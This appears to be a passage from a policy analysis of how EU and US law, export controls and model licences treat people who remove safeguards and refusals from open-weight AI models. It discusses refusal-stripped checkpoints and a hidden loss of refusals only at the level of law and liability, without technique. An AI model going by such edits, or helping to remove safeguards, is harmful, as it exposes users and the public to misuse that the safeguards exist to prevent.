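Under the EU AI Act, a business that puts an edited model into an app becomes the provider of an AI system, and separate rules apply to that role. For an ordinary chatbot, the main rule is to tell people that they are talking to a machine. The Act has no general requirement that a chatbot refuse to write malware.

The EU has gone further on sexual images. Bengio and colleagues report that modified open-weight image models have become the most common tools for making AI-generated child sexual abuse material. The July 2026 amendments to the Act ban systems made to produce such material, or to produce intimate images of identifiable people without their consent. The ban also covers systems supplied without reasonable safeguards against these uses. Providers have until 2 December 2026 to comply. According to the European Audiovisual Observatory (2026),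 the safeguards must account for foreseeable misuse and correct observed or reported misuse.

Someone who sells an image app built on a model with its safeguards removed could therefore break the law without intending anyone to misuse it. It is less clear whether the ban covers a person who uploads only the weights, because it applies to systems, and under the Act a model needs something more, such as a user interface, to become a system.

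Stricter rules for high-risk uses, such as ranking job applicants, will apply from 2 December 2027. Anyone who substantially modifies a high-risk system becomes its provider, regardless of how much compute they use. An employer who edited the refusals out of a recruitment model would have to consider whether the edit had also shifted the model's judgements, as Fafuła found it did with share-price predictions.

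Injured people may also be able to sue. Under the EU's revised product liability rules, which member states must adopt by December 2026, someone who substantially modifies a product outside the manufacturer's control and then supplies it counts as a manufacturer. The rules cover death, injury, and damage to consumers' property or data. They exclude free and open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity, so the hobbyist may not be liable under them either, but could still be liable under national negligence law.

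Hacker and Holweg propose dividing liability by comparing the modified model with the original. If only the modified model produces the harmful output, the modifier should be liable. A court would need a trustworthy copy of the original to make that comparison, which is another use for an attested reference. The developer might still share liability for failing to guard against a foreseeable alteration.

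### Enforcement in the EU

Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to fine providers of general-purpose models up to €15 million or 3% of global annual revenue. Providers have until August 2027 to bring models that were on the market before August 2025 into compliance.

The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) sets out how the Commission conducts investigations. It can demand access to a model's weights and hosting systems, and can have the provider switch off logs that would reveal what the investigators are testing. In urgent cases, it can keep a model off the market before opening formal proceedings. With access to the weights and hosting systems, an investigator could find a hidden loss of refusals like the one SecureBio found in GPT-6.2 Astra.

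According to CADE's *European Commission clarifies obligations for general-purpose AI models under AI Act*, the Commission's AI Office has so far relied mainly on technical discussions with companies. The office expects these discussions to intensify, and it expects to use its formal powers when they fail. This approach can work with a large company that wants to keep selling in Europe, but it seems unlikely to work with an anonymous account that publishes edited models.

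### The US framework and open weights

The United States has no federal law like the AI Act. *President Trump Signs Executive Order Establishing AI Cybersecurity and Frontier Model Framework* (Rubin, Gass and colleagues, 2026) explains that the order, signed on 2 June 2026, gave agencies until 1 August to design a voluntary framework for developers to consult the government before releasing a model. The government measures models' hacking abilities with classified tests. The law firm Pillsbury notes that the director of the National Security Agency decides which models score high enough to be "covered frontier models". Developers can give the government access to these models for up to 30 days before releasing them to trusted partners.

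The framework appears to include open-weight models. The definition in Taft's *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models* depends on cyber capability and does not mention how a developer releases the model. According to Mondaq's *New Executive Order Sets Voluntary Framework for AI Oversight and Cybersecurity*, the order states that it does not authorise mandatory licensing for the "development, publication, release, or distribution" of models. "Publication" fits downloadable weights better than API access, though this is an inference from the wording.

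The framework places no duty on anyone who removes a model's refusals after its release. The order instead directs the Attorney General to prioritize prosecuting people who use AI to break into or damage computers, which the law already forbids. Responsibility therefore falls mainly on the person who commits the crime, though general liability law may also apply to others.

A California bill, SB 1047, would have put more responsibility on developers of very expensive models by requiring them to take reasonable care that neither the models nor modified copies caused catastrophic harm. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024.

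### The withdrawal of 12 June

Ten days after the order, the US government showed it could restrict a hosted model without any licensing law. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) describes a letter requiring Anthropic to get a licence before exporting or transferring its Mythos and Fable models. The restriction covered foreigners anywhere in the world, including Anthropic's foreign employees. Anthropic responded by disabling Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for everyone.

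The government did not publish the letter. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* reports that, by Anthropic's account, officials were worried about ways to get past the models' safeguards. The Commerce Department lifted the controls on 30 June, after Anthropic added safeguards, and Fable 5 returned the next day.

Anthropic could cut off every user, strengthen the safeguards and restore access within 19 days because it held all the working copies. If it had published Fable's weights, the same letter might have stopped further downloads from Anthropic but would not have affected copies people already had.

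Central control also has drawbacks. Customers who had done nothing wrong lost access for almost three weeks. S&P Global (2026) reports that Jeffrey Kessler, the Commerce official in charge of export controls, told Congress that no other agencies had reviewed the decision and that none needed to. The German broadcaster DW reports that OpenAI was also asked to limit GPT-5.6 to vetted partners. Given these events, a developer might reasonably doubt how voluntary the framework is.

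### Licences that forbid removing safeguards

Developers of open-weight models can set their own rules through a licence, but they differ on whether to forbid removing safeguards.

| Model | Licence | Removing safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 | Meta's own | Forbidden |
| Gemma 3 | Google's own | Forbids circumventing safety filters or steering the model towards prohibited uses |
| Gemma 4 | Apache 2.0, a standard open-source licence | No ban |
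| gpt-oss | Apache 2.0, with a short usage policy | No ban, but users must obey the law |

Google's wording for Gemma 3 is less clear than Meta's, because it is unclear whether a trained refusal counts as a "safety filter". Google also requires anyone who distributes a modified Gemma 3 to pass on the restrictions, but this helps only if each recipient follows them or Google enforces them.

The bans do not seem to have deterred many people. Hurtado's audit used public checkpoints from the Llama and Gemma families that had lost their refusals, and such models are easy to find on Hugging Face. A licence gives the developer grounds to demand a takedown or sue, but the developer first has to identify the uploader and decide the case is worth the expense. The licence gives no rights to people harmed by the edited model.

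The AI Act may discourage developers from banning the removal of safeguards. Its open-source exemptions apply only if the licence lets anyone alter the model freely, which the European Commission takes to mean without payment "or other restrictions". Apache 2.0 meets this condition, but a licence that forbids removing refusals probably does not. A developer who imposes such a ban on a model below the systemic-risk threshold could therefore face more paperwork than one who does not.
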